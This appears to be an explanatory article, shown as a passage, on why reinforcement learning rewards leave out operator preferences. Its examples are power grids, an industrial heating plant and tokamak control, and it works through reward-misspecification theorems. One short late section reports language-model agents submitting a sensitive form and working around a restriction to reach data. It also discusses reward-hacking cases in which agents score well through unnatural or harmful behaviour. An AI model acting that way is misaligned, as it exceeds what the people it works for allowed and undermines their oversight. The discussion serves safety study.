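# Aligning reinforcement learning agents with operator preferences their reward functions leave out

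## Reward functions, operators and what operators want

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each decision the agent receives a number, its reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers have tried the method on power grids, cooling plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft. The people who operate these systems remain responsible for them when an agent gives advice or takes over part of the work.

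These operators usually want more from an agent than its reward function captures. They want it to stay well away from limits, to behave in ways they can understand, and to leave them a way to recover if something goes wrong. Aligning an agent with operator preferences means getting it to respect these preferences even when its designers did not write them into the reward. The high-voltage power grid is a convenient example because grid companies have published their simulators, several of their reward functions and a good deal of their reasoning.

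### A power grid as a Markov decision process

A transmission grid carries electricity from power stations to regional networks. Lines run between substations, and each line has a thermal limit, the most power it can carry before it overheats and sags towards the ground. Power divides among the lines according to physics, and operators can't send it down a chosen route. When one line drops out, its share moves to the others and may overload them. Operators can shift the flows by paying power stations to change their output (redispatch) or by changing switches in the substations, which costs almost nothing.

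Researchers model this job as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of repeated decisions under uncertainty. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) set one up in *RL2Grid* with the help of several European grid companies. The *state* is the output of each generator, the demand at each point, and the loading and status of each line at a given moment. An *action* is a switching operation or a redispatch order. The *transition* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. It covers the physics of power flow and chance events such as a storm that takes out a line. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the grid got there.

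The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step. In *RL2Grid* it is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The survival term adds a constant for every step the grid stays up. The overload term rises with the spare capacity on the lines and turns negative when lines are overloaded. The cost term subtracts the price of redispatch and of energy lost in transmission.

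An agent that chased only the next reward would be short-sighted, so training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over a whole run with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A designer who chooses $\gamma = 0.99$ with five-minute steps is deciding that a reward an hour away counts for about 89% of an immediate one, and a reward a day away for less than 6%.

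The agent's *policy*, usually a neural network, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Because chance affects the return, the goal is the policy with the highest expected return. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys agents trained this way, most of them in Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid company RTE. The agent acts, the simulator calculates the new flows and returns a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy. A run in *RL2Grid* covers a month, or more than 8,000 decisions, unless the grid collapses first. The data are realistic but synthetic. Researchers train agents in simulation because a collapse there does no real damage.

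In this set-up, the training objective ranks two policies equally if they have the same expected return, no matter how differently control-room operators would judge them.

### Designer, operator and public

The designer writes the reward function and has a lot of discretion in doing so. Van der Sar and colleagues found many different reward functions for much the same grid task. In some cases they could recover the function only from published code, because the designers had not documented it.

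"Operator" here means the engineer or team in the control room, although the industry also calls companies such as RTE "transmission system operators". *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes highly trained engineers who explore solutions by hand, check them in a simulation tool and rely mainly on experience to find the right remedy. Learning an unfamiliar part of the system can take them months. Marot and colleagues, who work at RTE, argue that only humans can reasonably provide the responsibility, accountability and explanations that running a grid demands. If so, operators must answer for an agent's actions even though they didn't choose its objective.

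The public, or the owner, also has a stake, because it pays the bills and suffers the blackouts. Congestion management cost Germany €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*. Cheap switching could save part of that, but here the parties' interests can conflict. In *Power Grid Topology Control*, Han, Xu and Hill (2026) report that an optimiser minimising only generation cost on a standard 118-node test grid switches off 42 lines and cuts the cost by 18.68%. They warn that removing so many lines may compromise security and stability. They also show that switching off just five lines saves 13%, so most of the public's gain was available with far less disruption.

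An agent that satisfies its operator does not necessarily serve everyone else. An overcautious operator can waste a great deal of money, though the cheaper plan is not always in the public's interest. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) treats operators, supervisors and regulators as separate stakeholders, and gives a regulatory officer the job of checking decisions against agreed standards.

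### N-1 security and the reference topology

Two pieces of grid practice explain much of what operators ask for. N-1 security is the rule that the loss of any single component must not overload the rest. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) gives it a legal definition: after such a loss, the elements still in operation must be able to cope with the new situation without breaching security limits. For line loading, Westerbeck and colleagues write the condition as

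$$\max_{o \in \mathcal{O}} |f_e^{(o)}| \le \bar{f}_e \quad \text{for every line } e$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the list of possible outages, $f_e^{(o)}$ is the flow on line $e$ after outage $o$, and $\bar{f}_e$ is the line's limit. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each at 60% of its limit. Neither is overloaded. But if one fails, the other must carry 120%, so the pair is not N-1 secure.

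Training environments often apply a weaker rule. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that the basic Grid2Op rules do not account for outages, so an agent can do well while the grid is one failure away from an overload. Some versions add an opponent that disconnects lines during the run. This helps, but it tests only a sample of failures, whereas a control room would check the whole list. Marchesini and colleagues list exhaustive N-1 testing as a future improvement.

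The reference topology is the normal switching state of the grid. Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two electrical nodes and reroutes the power. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) defines the reference topology as the configuration with every coupler closed. It measures distance from that configuration by *topological depth*, the number of extra busbars that open couplers create. A grid with three substations each split in two has a depth of three.

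Operators have good reasons to stay near the fully meshed state. Westerbeck and colleagues write that heavy switching moves the grid away from this "well-understood" state towards less secure ones. The Dutch grid company TenneT uses the hours spent away from the reference topology as one of its four planning criteria.

### Margins, interpretability and recovery paths

A *safety margin* is the distance an operator keeps between the operating point and a limit. For example, the N-1 rule allows a worst-case line loading (the flow on a line as a percentage of its thermal limit) of up to 100%. An operator who plans for no more than 90% is keeping a margin of ten percentage points. Few operators would be comfortable with a plan at 99%, even though it satisfies the rule, because the margin covers what the calculation leaves out. Groeneveld and colleagues, for instance, treat the forecasts as exact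 and use a simplified model of power flow. They caution that a result below 100% does not by itself certify voltage security, dynamic stability or the behaviour of protection equipment.

*Interpretability* is the degree to which an operator can predict, follow and inspect what the agent does. It concerns the agent's behaviour as much as the inside of its neural network, because unfamiliar switching states can be hard to predict. In *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026), the best solution to one real-world problem split a substation into three nodes instead of the usual two. Such a plan may be excellent, but operators who rely on experience have seen fewer states like it, so they find it harder to foresee what the next fault would do. Limited time adds to the difficulty. Westerbeck and colleagues report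 that manual switching plans take about 45 minutes in Germany and under 30 in Belgium, and that an automatic tool must finish within 15 minutes to leave people time for review.

A *recovery path* is a sequence of actions that brings the system from its present state back to a known safe condition. Each action must be possible when it is taken, and every state along the way must respect the limits. For a grid, the obvious condition to return to is the reference topology. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) gives the example of a five-node grid that must change both its switches and its generator output to reach a cheaper state. Changing the generators first breaks the limits of the old topology, and changing the switches first breaks the limits of the new one. Only a longer sequence that alternates between the two stays safe throughout. Returning to the reference topology can be difficult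 for the same reason.

Recovery also takes time. By default, Grid2Op lets an agent change one substation per five-minute step, so an agent that has split five substations needs at least five steps to restore them, and longer if any switch is still in its compulsory rest period. In European law, the European Commission defines operational security as the capability to retain a normal state or return to one as soon as possible, and two grids with identical line loadings can differ greatly in that capability.

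### What counts as an omitted preference

An omitted preference is something the operator wants from the agent's behaviour that the reward does not measure, so which preferences are omitted depends on the reward. One agent in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues received 1 for each step the grid survived and 0 if it collapsed, which leaves out spare line capacity. Other designers reward spare capacity on every line, and one included a term for closeness to the reference topology. The *RL2Grid* reward covers spare capacity but not topology, although Marchesini and colleagues state that operators prefer to keep the starting configuration under normal conditions. Their successful agents tended to reconfigure the grid actively.

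An operator preference that the reward function leaves out need not conflict with it. When van der Sar and colleagues added a rule that returns a 14-substation grid to its reference topology in calm periods, the share of runs their agent completed rose from 78.6% to 88.8% in the best setting. The agent had not learned to do this on its own, and Marchesini and colleagues note that learning to return to the reference topology is hard when the number of possible actions is very large.

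Two other failures look similar to operators but have different causes. First, an agent may violate a hard limit that its designers did specify. Marchesini and colleagues trained agents with explicit constraints on overloads, and these agents broke the limits more severely than the unconstrained ones, probably because the constrained problem was so hard to learn. Second, a reward may inaccurately measure what it is meant to control. The agent that won a 2020 grid competition learned from a reward based on energy losses, which tend to rise when lines are overloaded. This proxy worked well, but if the agent had found a way to cut total losses while overloading one line, the reward would have risen despite the overload it was meant to discourage.

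The remedies also differ. A better algorithm might fix the limit violation, and measuring line loading directly would replace the stand-in. But a designer would still have to learn from the operators that they like to be near the reference topology.

### Five positions and three questions

The most direct proposal is for designers to add the missing preferences to the reward as extra terms. Other engineers would keep the preferences separate, as constraints the agent must meet, and back them with a shield that blocks unsafe actions or a simple controller that takes over when the agent gets into trouble. A third proposal is for the agent to learn the preferences from operators, by observing them or by asking which of two stretches of behaviour they think is better. Some researchers would instead build agents that treat the written reward as incomplete, and that act cautiously or ask for guidance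 where it may have left something out. Others would have the software only find a set of good plans and let the operator choose among them.

These positions differ on three questions. The first is what a reward can express, since a safety margin or the ability to undo an action may not reduce to a sum of per-step values. The second is how far operators can be trusted as a guide. Their caution rests on long experience, but Marot and colleagues warn that familiar remedies may stop working as the energy transition changes how grids behave. The third is whether agents can be trained to be interpretable at all, since interpretability depends on what a particular operator already knows as well as on what the agent does.

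## Why operator preferences go missing, and what optimisation does to them

Designers start with a task, such as keeping a grid running or heating a factory cheaply, and write a reward from which an agent can learn it. They tend to leave out operators' preferences about *how* the agent should do the task, usually without meaning to. This happens partly because of what the preferences are like and partly because of how people write rewards.

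### Reward design by trial and error

A designer usually writes a reward function, trains an agent, looks at what it does and adjusts the function. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had found the same approach for all eight self-driving publications whose researchers described their process. The researchers had chosen a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms until the agent drove satisfactorily. The person training the agent decides what counts as satisfactory, so a car that brakes late but always stops in time will keep braking late unless that person happens to mind.

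Even a fully specified goal is hard to turn into a reward. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a task far simpler than anything in a control room. An agent on a small grid had to stay fed for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. The experts knew exactly how the study would score their agents, but 53% of them wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from the behaviour they intended.

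One cause was that the experts judged each situation on its own, whereas the agent maximises a total over the whole run. Suppose a designer gives the agent 1 point for each step when it is fed and not thirsty, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is hungry and thirsty. The ranking looks sensible. But if the food and water are five steps apart and the agent gets thirsty about once in ten steps, an agent that goes back and forth between them averages at most about 0.5 points a step, while one that stays by the water and never eats averages more than 0.6.

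Trial and error also tests the reward and the learning algorithm together. Booth and colleagues ranked many reward functions by how well the resulting agents did, and found that the ranking under one algorithm or setting was largely uncorrelated with the ranking under another. An agent may therefore respect an unwritten preference by luck, and stop after its designers retrain it with a different algorithm.

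### Tacit knowledge and missing prices

Some of what operators want is hard to write down. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that experienced grid operators use extensive knowledge that mathematics cannot adequately represent. This is their judgement as engineers in the industry, not a finding from a study of operators. They also note that control rooms rely on rules and manuals as well as experience, so some of what operators know is written down.

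A preference that an operator can state in one sentence may still take a lot of work to specify. Marot and colleagues ran a competition in which agents had to warn the operator of trouble in good time, but not too often. To score this, they modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled at 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and it scored best at 35 minutes. Each of these numbers is an assumption about operators, and Marot and colleagues say that they may adjust the 35 minutes in future competitions.

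Other preferences are easy to state but have no price. A reward usually adds its terms together, so they need a common unit, and in an industrial plant the obvious unit is money. Gas and electricity have market prices, but Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, point out that many other objectives, including security of supply and wear on equipment, have no direct monetary value. The designer has to weight these objectives against the costs to reflect the operator's priorities. But an operator who has never had to trade a degree of temperature against a euro of gas may not be able to supply those weights. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also found penalty values hard to elicit.

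### Context and the distance between designer and operator

An operator's preferences can change with the situation. At the factory that Lademann and colleagues studied, the heating network should supply water at 70°C during production but only 55°C when it is just heating the building. This rule is explicit, so a designer can include it. Many other preferences come up only in situations the designer did not have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes designers as thinking of some training scenarios and making sure the reward works in those. When the agent later meets a new kind of terrain, for example, the same reward may lead to behaviour nobody wanted.

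It is hard to predict which new situations will cause trouble. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Some of the most revealing environments ranked as easy under simple rules for judging difficulty. Similarly, a grid designer who tests an agent only on the stormiest weeks could miss a problem that shows up on a quiet night.

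Trial and error also corrects only the problems the designer notices, which may not be the ones the operator would notice. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely the preferences implied by a reward match those of a human stakeholder, so that a designer can check the reward against someone else's judgement. The measure depends on the stakeholder's answers, so it may mislead the designer if those answers do not reflect what the stakeholder believes.

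Operators could point out some of the omissions if they could see the reward function, but researchers often publish too little detail. Of the ten self-driving papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined most closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. Even with a full description, an operator would need to work out what behaviour the reward function encourages.

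### Preferences that people notice only when an agent breaks them

Some preferences seem too obvious to mention. Someone who asks a robot to walk is unlikely to add that it should face forwards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic, the University of Edinburgh and other institutions, shows what can happen when such preferences go unstated in systems that automate reward design by trial and error. A language model writes several reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and the model then revises the reward based on the results.

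Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained agents and rated whether each did its task and whether it did so in the way they expected, which they called naturalness. Of 67 trained policies for simulated humanoid robots, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed wildly. To test whether the training method was to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned comparable scores, so the benchmark's reward was at least partly at fault.

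In a more serious example, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward for the task, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this is enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate reward representing human preferences, but someone watching only the video could easily have missed the problem, because contact force is hard to see. Raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark scores for simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but only weakly for assistive ones (0.36).

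The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it can't establish how common such behaviour is. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). This suggests that people may differ on what looks right even when they agree that the task is done, though few would accept a walking robot that hops backwards.

Having a language model design the reward does not remove the difficulty, because the task description it starts from usually leaves out much of how the task should be done. The researchers expect better automated design to widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Waiting for an agent to break a preference and then adding a reward term is reasonable in a simulator, but it is a poor way to discover how hard a robot should press on a real arm.

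### Why an omitted preference ends at its minimum

Optimisation often changes the things a reward function omits, which makes the omission matter more. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model to show why this happens.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. A person's utility, $U(s)$, is the true value of the state and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so having more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute $s_i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$.

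The designer gives the agent a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$. The agent then changes the state gradually, passing only through possible states, and pushes the proxy as high as it can go. Theorem 1 concerns any continuous proxy that strictly rises with each attribute it includes. If the state converges to some point $s^*$, then

$$s_k^* = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k$$

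To prove this, suppose the agent has reached the state with the highest possible proxy value, but some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly frees resources that the agent can use to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value, which contradicts the assumption. The argument does not require the proxy to penalise the omitted attribute, only that the attribute uses resources that could increase the proxy value.

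A plant gives a simple illustration. Let $x$ be the savings an agent achieves and $m$ the safety margin it leaves, both at least zero. Suppose that the physics of the plant allows any combination with

$$x^2 + m^2 \le 100$$

and that the true value is $x + m$. The reward measures only $x$. The table follows an invented run that starts with full margin and no savings and moves along the edge of what is possible.

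| Savings $x$ | Margin $m$ | True value $x + m$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 9.9 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The best point has equal savings and margin and a value of about 14.1. Maximising savings alone gives a value of 10 and no margin. The agent makes the operator better off for the first part of the run, so a trial that stopped at $x = 6$ would look like a success. The damage comes late, when gaining the last 0.1 of savings removes 1.4 of margin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in an example about online content recommendation, where the proxy includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but leaves out diversity and community well-being.

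Theorem 1 does not prove that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this state "may not even be suboptimal", because an attribute's lowest possible value may be acceptable. If a plant's protection equipment always preserves a margin that satisfies the operator, an agent that uses up everything beyond that margin does no harm.

### When the loss can grow without limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy is sure to become costly. Take the set of states that are both possible and worth at least some level $u$:

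$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

This set must be compact, which here means closed and bounded, for every $u$. Roughly, if the world is changed far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less than $u$.

The other condition is that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the sets are compact, then for any level $u$, any proxy of the kind described above and any omitted attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$. Whenever the attribute's minimum, $b_k$, is below $B$, optimising the proxy eventually brings the true value down to $u$ or lower. The converse also holds, so without compactness the guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

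Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect compactness to diminishing returns. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

which is roughly the value gained for each unit of resource spent on it. The sets are compact if the sensitivity of every attribute never rises as that attribute grows and eventually tends to zero, provided that $U$ and $C$ are each sums of separate terms and that the resource cost of each attribute never becomes negligible. Under these conditions an agent that keeps raising one attribute must keep lowering others, and the exchange gets steadily worse.

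A second invented plant shows why the minimum margin matters. This plant can run past its limit, so its margin can go below zero, and its possible states satisfy $m + x^2/20 \le 10$ with $x \ge 0$. The true value is again $x + m$, and the best point, at $x = 10$ and $m = 5$, is worth 15. If the margin cannot fall below −10, an agent that maximises savings ends at $x = 20$, with a true value of 10. If the margin can fall to −35, the agent ends at $x = 30$, with a true value of −5. As the minimum gets lower, the true value falls without bound. Equipment that reliably stops the plant near its limit would therefore contain the loss, even if the reward left out the margin.

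The theorems describe where optimisation leads if it continues, but real agents often stop training well short of the best possible policy. The model also assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources, whereas some operator preferences help the task, as returning to the reference topology did on the 14-substation grid. Finally, the model treats an attribute as either present in the proxy or absent from it, so it does not cover a preference that the reward includes but weights too lightly.

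Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two ways to avoid the loss. If the agent can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard to require when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Alternatively, a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. This can guarantee improvement for a while, provided the agent neither wastes resources nor changes the world too fast for the person to react.

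Learning the reward from data does not avoid the problem either. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a learned reward can have a low average error on its data and still produce a policy that does much worse than the best one. This happens mainly because optimisation changes the agent's behaviour, which leads it into situations unlike those in the data.

### A factory heating system in simulation and in practice

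Lademann and colleagues give one of the few detailed accounts of such an agent running a real industrial energy system. The agent ran at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, Germany, a testbed with real machines. The factory's high-temperature heating network has a gas boiler, two combined heat and power units that burn gas to produce both heat and electricity, and a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge. A separate buffer tank sits between the equipment that produces heat and the equipment that uses it.

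A rule-based controller normally runs the network, but in the experiment a reinforcement learning agent made the high-level decisions. Every three minutes, the agent chose one of three settings for each heat and power unit, the boiler and the storage tank. If the temperature of the buffer tank left its permitted range, the rule-based controller took over until the temperature recovered.

Besides the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance, the reward included penalties for temperature deviations, switching equipment on, running a unit for less than its minimum time and ending a training run early. The designers used the rule-based controller as a reference for setting the weights. They also prevented the agent from switching off a heat and power unit before it had run for three hours, the manufacturer's minimum for the mean runtime. Longer runs are generally better because each start and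 stop adds wear.

The agent learned in a simulator that its designers had calibrated with measurements from the plant. Over a two-day check, the simulator's totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. The designers then compared the agent with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three days on the real plant. These tests were part of a larger benchmark. *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) provides data for the benchmark, which also cover two other kinds of controller.

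| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, agent | Real plant, rules | Real plant, agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh), lower is better | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply deviation below target (K), lower is better | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%), higher is better | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean runtime of heat and power units (h), higher is better | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
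| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh), lower is better | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward, higher is better | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the agent earned more reward than the rule-based controller, cut operating costs by 18%, and did better on supply, efficiency and emissions. But the mean runtime of the heat and power units fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4, not far above the enforced minimum of three.

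The designers had not omitted wear from the reward, so Theorem 1 probably doesn't explain why a quantity that operators care about fell almost to its minimum. The reward penalised every switch-on and any run that was too short. Once a run had passed three hours, the second penalty no longer applied, and the penalty for switching on again seems to have been too small to keep the runs long. The more likely fault is that the switch-on penalty had too little weight, or that training failed to find a better policy. The difference between the simulator and the plant can't explain the fall, which happened inside the simulator.

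That difference probably explains most of the supply problem. On the real plant, the agent's supply deviation was 3.5 K, against 1.1 K for the rule-based controller. The reward penalised temperature deviations, and in simulation the agent had kept them slightly smaller than the rules did. Lademann and colleagues conclude that the agent's performance did not fully transfer from the simulator to the plant, and they link the much lower total reward to the supply problem. The exact size of the performance difference is uncertain, because the real tests lasted only three days and began from different initial states.

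The short runtimes did not reappear on the real plant, where runs averaged 10.8 hours under the agent and 11.2 under the rules. This is weak evidence that the problem had gone away, because the agent never used the second heat and power unit, and a single unit has time for only about six runs of that length in three days.

The clearest omission from the reward was familiarity. In both settings the agent kept the storage tank permanently active and frequently switched it between charging and discharging. This helped keep the system stable by increasing its thermal inertia, but it was very different from how the rule-based controller ran the plant, and no term in the reward measured that difference. Lademann and colleagues remark that such unfamiliar operating patterns may reduce operator acceptance even when an agent performs well, and that the challenge goes beyond explaining individual actions.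 They did not measure this effect, but it is a reasonable expectation and fits what grid engineers report about operators who rely on experience.

The agent's unfamiliar pattern did not make full use of the plant, because it failed to take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of forecasts, the weighting and delay of rewards, and a discount factor that gave too little importance to the future. On the real plant, operating costs were slightly higher under the agent than under the controller it replaced, so there were no large savings that might have led an operator to accept its strange behaviour.

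### Language-model agents

AI companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that browse websites, write code and fill in forms. A reward that mainly reflects whether the agent finished its task may leave out much of what people want from how the agent does it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, or got around a restriction to reach data. In most cases the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. The comparison with plant control is loose, because some of the restrictions were explicit barriers rather than unstated preferences, and the incidents alone do not establish that a training reward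 caused the behaviour. But people who delegate a task generally expect an agent to stop at a barrier, and they may not think to say so until an agent has gone around one.

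## The case for writing the preferences into the reward

The most direct way to handle an omitted preference is to add it to the reward. The best argument for doing so is that an agent makes trade-offs whether or not anyone specifies them. An agent that runs a power line at 92% of its limit accepts some chance of an overload in return for the power the line carries, even if nobody chose that chance. If the reward doesn't set this trade-off, it will depend on the simulator, the learning algorithm and when training stopped, and an operator can't inspect the result. Writing the trade-off into the reward makes it a number that an operator can read, dispute and ask to change.

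A reward can also cover things that nobody can measure on the real plant. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that the agent needs its reward only during training, so a reward term can use any quantity the simulator calculates.

### Weighted sums and their alternatives

Designers usually combine several preferences in a weighted sum, as in the *RL2Grid* reward for power grids. The ratio of two weights sets the rate at which the agent trades one preference for another. If the reward gives 1 point for each euro saved and 50 points for each megawatt of safety margin, the agent will give up a megawatt of margin whenever that saves more than €50. It will make this trade whether the margin is ample or nearly gone, unless the designer makes each megawatt worth more as the margin shrinks. A preference can also be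 included in the sum and still be outweighed, as the ETA factory's short runtimes suggest.

Engineers who control fusion experiments have moved away from plain sums of reward terms. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot plasma in place. Its operators want the plasma to keep a certain current, position and shape, and the coils to stay within their limits. In 2022 a learned controller ran all 19 control coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. At first it tended to use the coils in a combination that put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure, so its designers added a reward term for keeping two of the coil currents close together.

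Tracey and colleagues refined this controller's reward. They turn each error into a score $x_i$ between 0 and 1, which reaches 1 at an error they call "good" and falls to 0.1 at one they call "bad". They then combine the scores, using a weight $w_i$ for each:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, x_i\, e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is a weighted average. With $\alpha$ well below zero it is close to the lowest score, and engineers call it a smooth minimum. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) uses $\alpha = -5$ for a simulated start-up of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. According to the paper, a plain sum lets the agent trade one objective for another, whereas the smooth minimum rewards it for improving whichever objective is currently worst. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control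 using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) multiplies two scores instead. Two invented policies show the difference.

| Scores on two objectives | Average | Smooth minimum ($\alpha = -5$) | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

All of these rules still involve exchange rates. In Choi and colleagues' reward, the score for the plasma's stored energy falls to 0.1 at an error of 200 megajoules, and the score for its safety factor, a number engineers use to judge stability, falls to 0.1 at an error of 2.0, so the two errors count as equally bad. An operator who disagrees can at least see which number to dispute.

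However, changing the number can have surprising effects. Tracey and colleagues made the shape score stricter by halving the "bad" error and requiring zero error for full marks. In a simple task, where the agent only had to hold the plasma steady, the average shape error in simulation fell from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm. They then made a similar change in a harder task, where the agent had to bring two points of the magnetic field close together. Agents trained on the strict reward from the start did worse, with a position error of 1.20 cm instead of 0.67 cm, because they seldom got close enough to the goal to receive any reward. Training on the lenient reward first and the strict one afterwards reduced the error to 0.29 cm, even though the strict reward expressed the same preference in both cases. Tracey and colleagues fairly describe reward design as "an art", which is a problem for anyone who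 hopes that operators will adjust the formula themselves.

Seemingly minor details of a reward can matter as much as its weights. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested learned controllers on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The reward scored the average distance between the plasma's edge and its target, so a large error on one side could count the same as a small error all round. In one test the controller kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to higher plasma pressure than in the reference case and to the controller's use of 15% less total coil current. The averaging probably didn't cause the shift, but it would have kept the penalty for it small. The later EAST reward, from a team with several of the same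 members, depends most on the worst of eight points on the edge.

That reward also includes a large bonus. Adishchev and colleagues wanted the agent to detach the plasma from the inner wall, which it might otherwise never try, so they added one point for every time step after detachment. All the other objectives together can earn at most one point. Around detachment, the agent stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified. They had expected the bonus to make the agent follow the other objectives less closely for a short while, and they suggest that the odd shape may help stability. An operator who cared about the planned shape could have predicted the problem from the reward formula.

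### Penalties that begin before a limit

A designer can write a safety margin into the reward by starting the penalty before the limit is reached. In the EAST reward, the score for coil current stays at 1 up to 95% of the coil's rating, then falls in a straight line to 0.05 at 100%. In three simulated test runs, the highest coil current was between 83% and 89% of the rating. A smoother version is based on logarithmic barriers, an optimisation tool in which the penalty grows ever more steeply near the limit. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024) uses such penalties for an agent that lowers the plasma current towards a safe shutdown, and sets a minimum reward to keep the values finite.

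A margin can also appear without an early penalty, if the agent is uncertain about the outcome and overshooting is expensive. Suppose an agent sets a target flow $t$ on a power line with a limit of 100 MW. The actual flow is $t + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 MW. Each megawatt carried earns 1 point, and each megawatt over the limit costs $c$ points. The expected reward is

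$$E[R] = t - c\,E[\max(0,\; t + \varepsilon - 100)]$$

Raising the target by one small step always earns that step. It adds to the overload only when the line is already over its limit, so the expected cost is $c$ times the probability of an overload. The best target is the one at which the gain and the cost are equal:

$$P(t + \varepsilon > 100) = \frac{1}{c}$$

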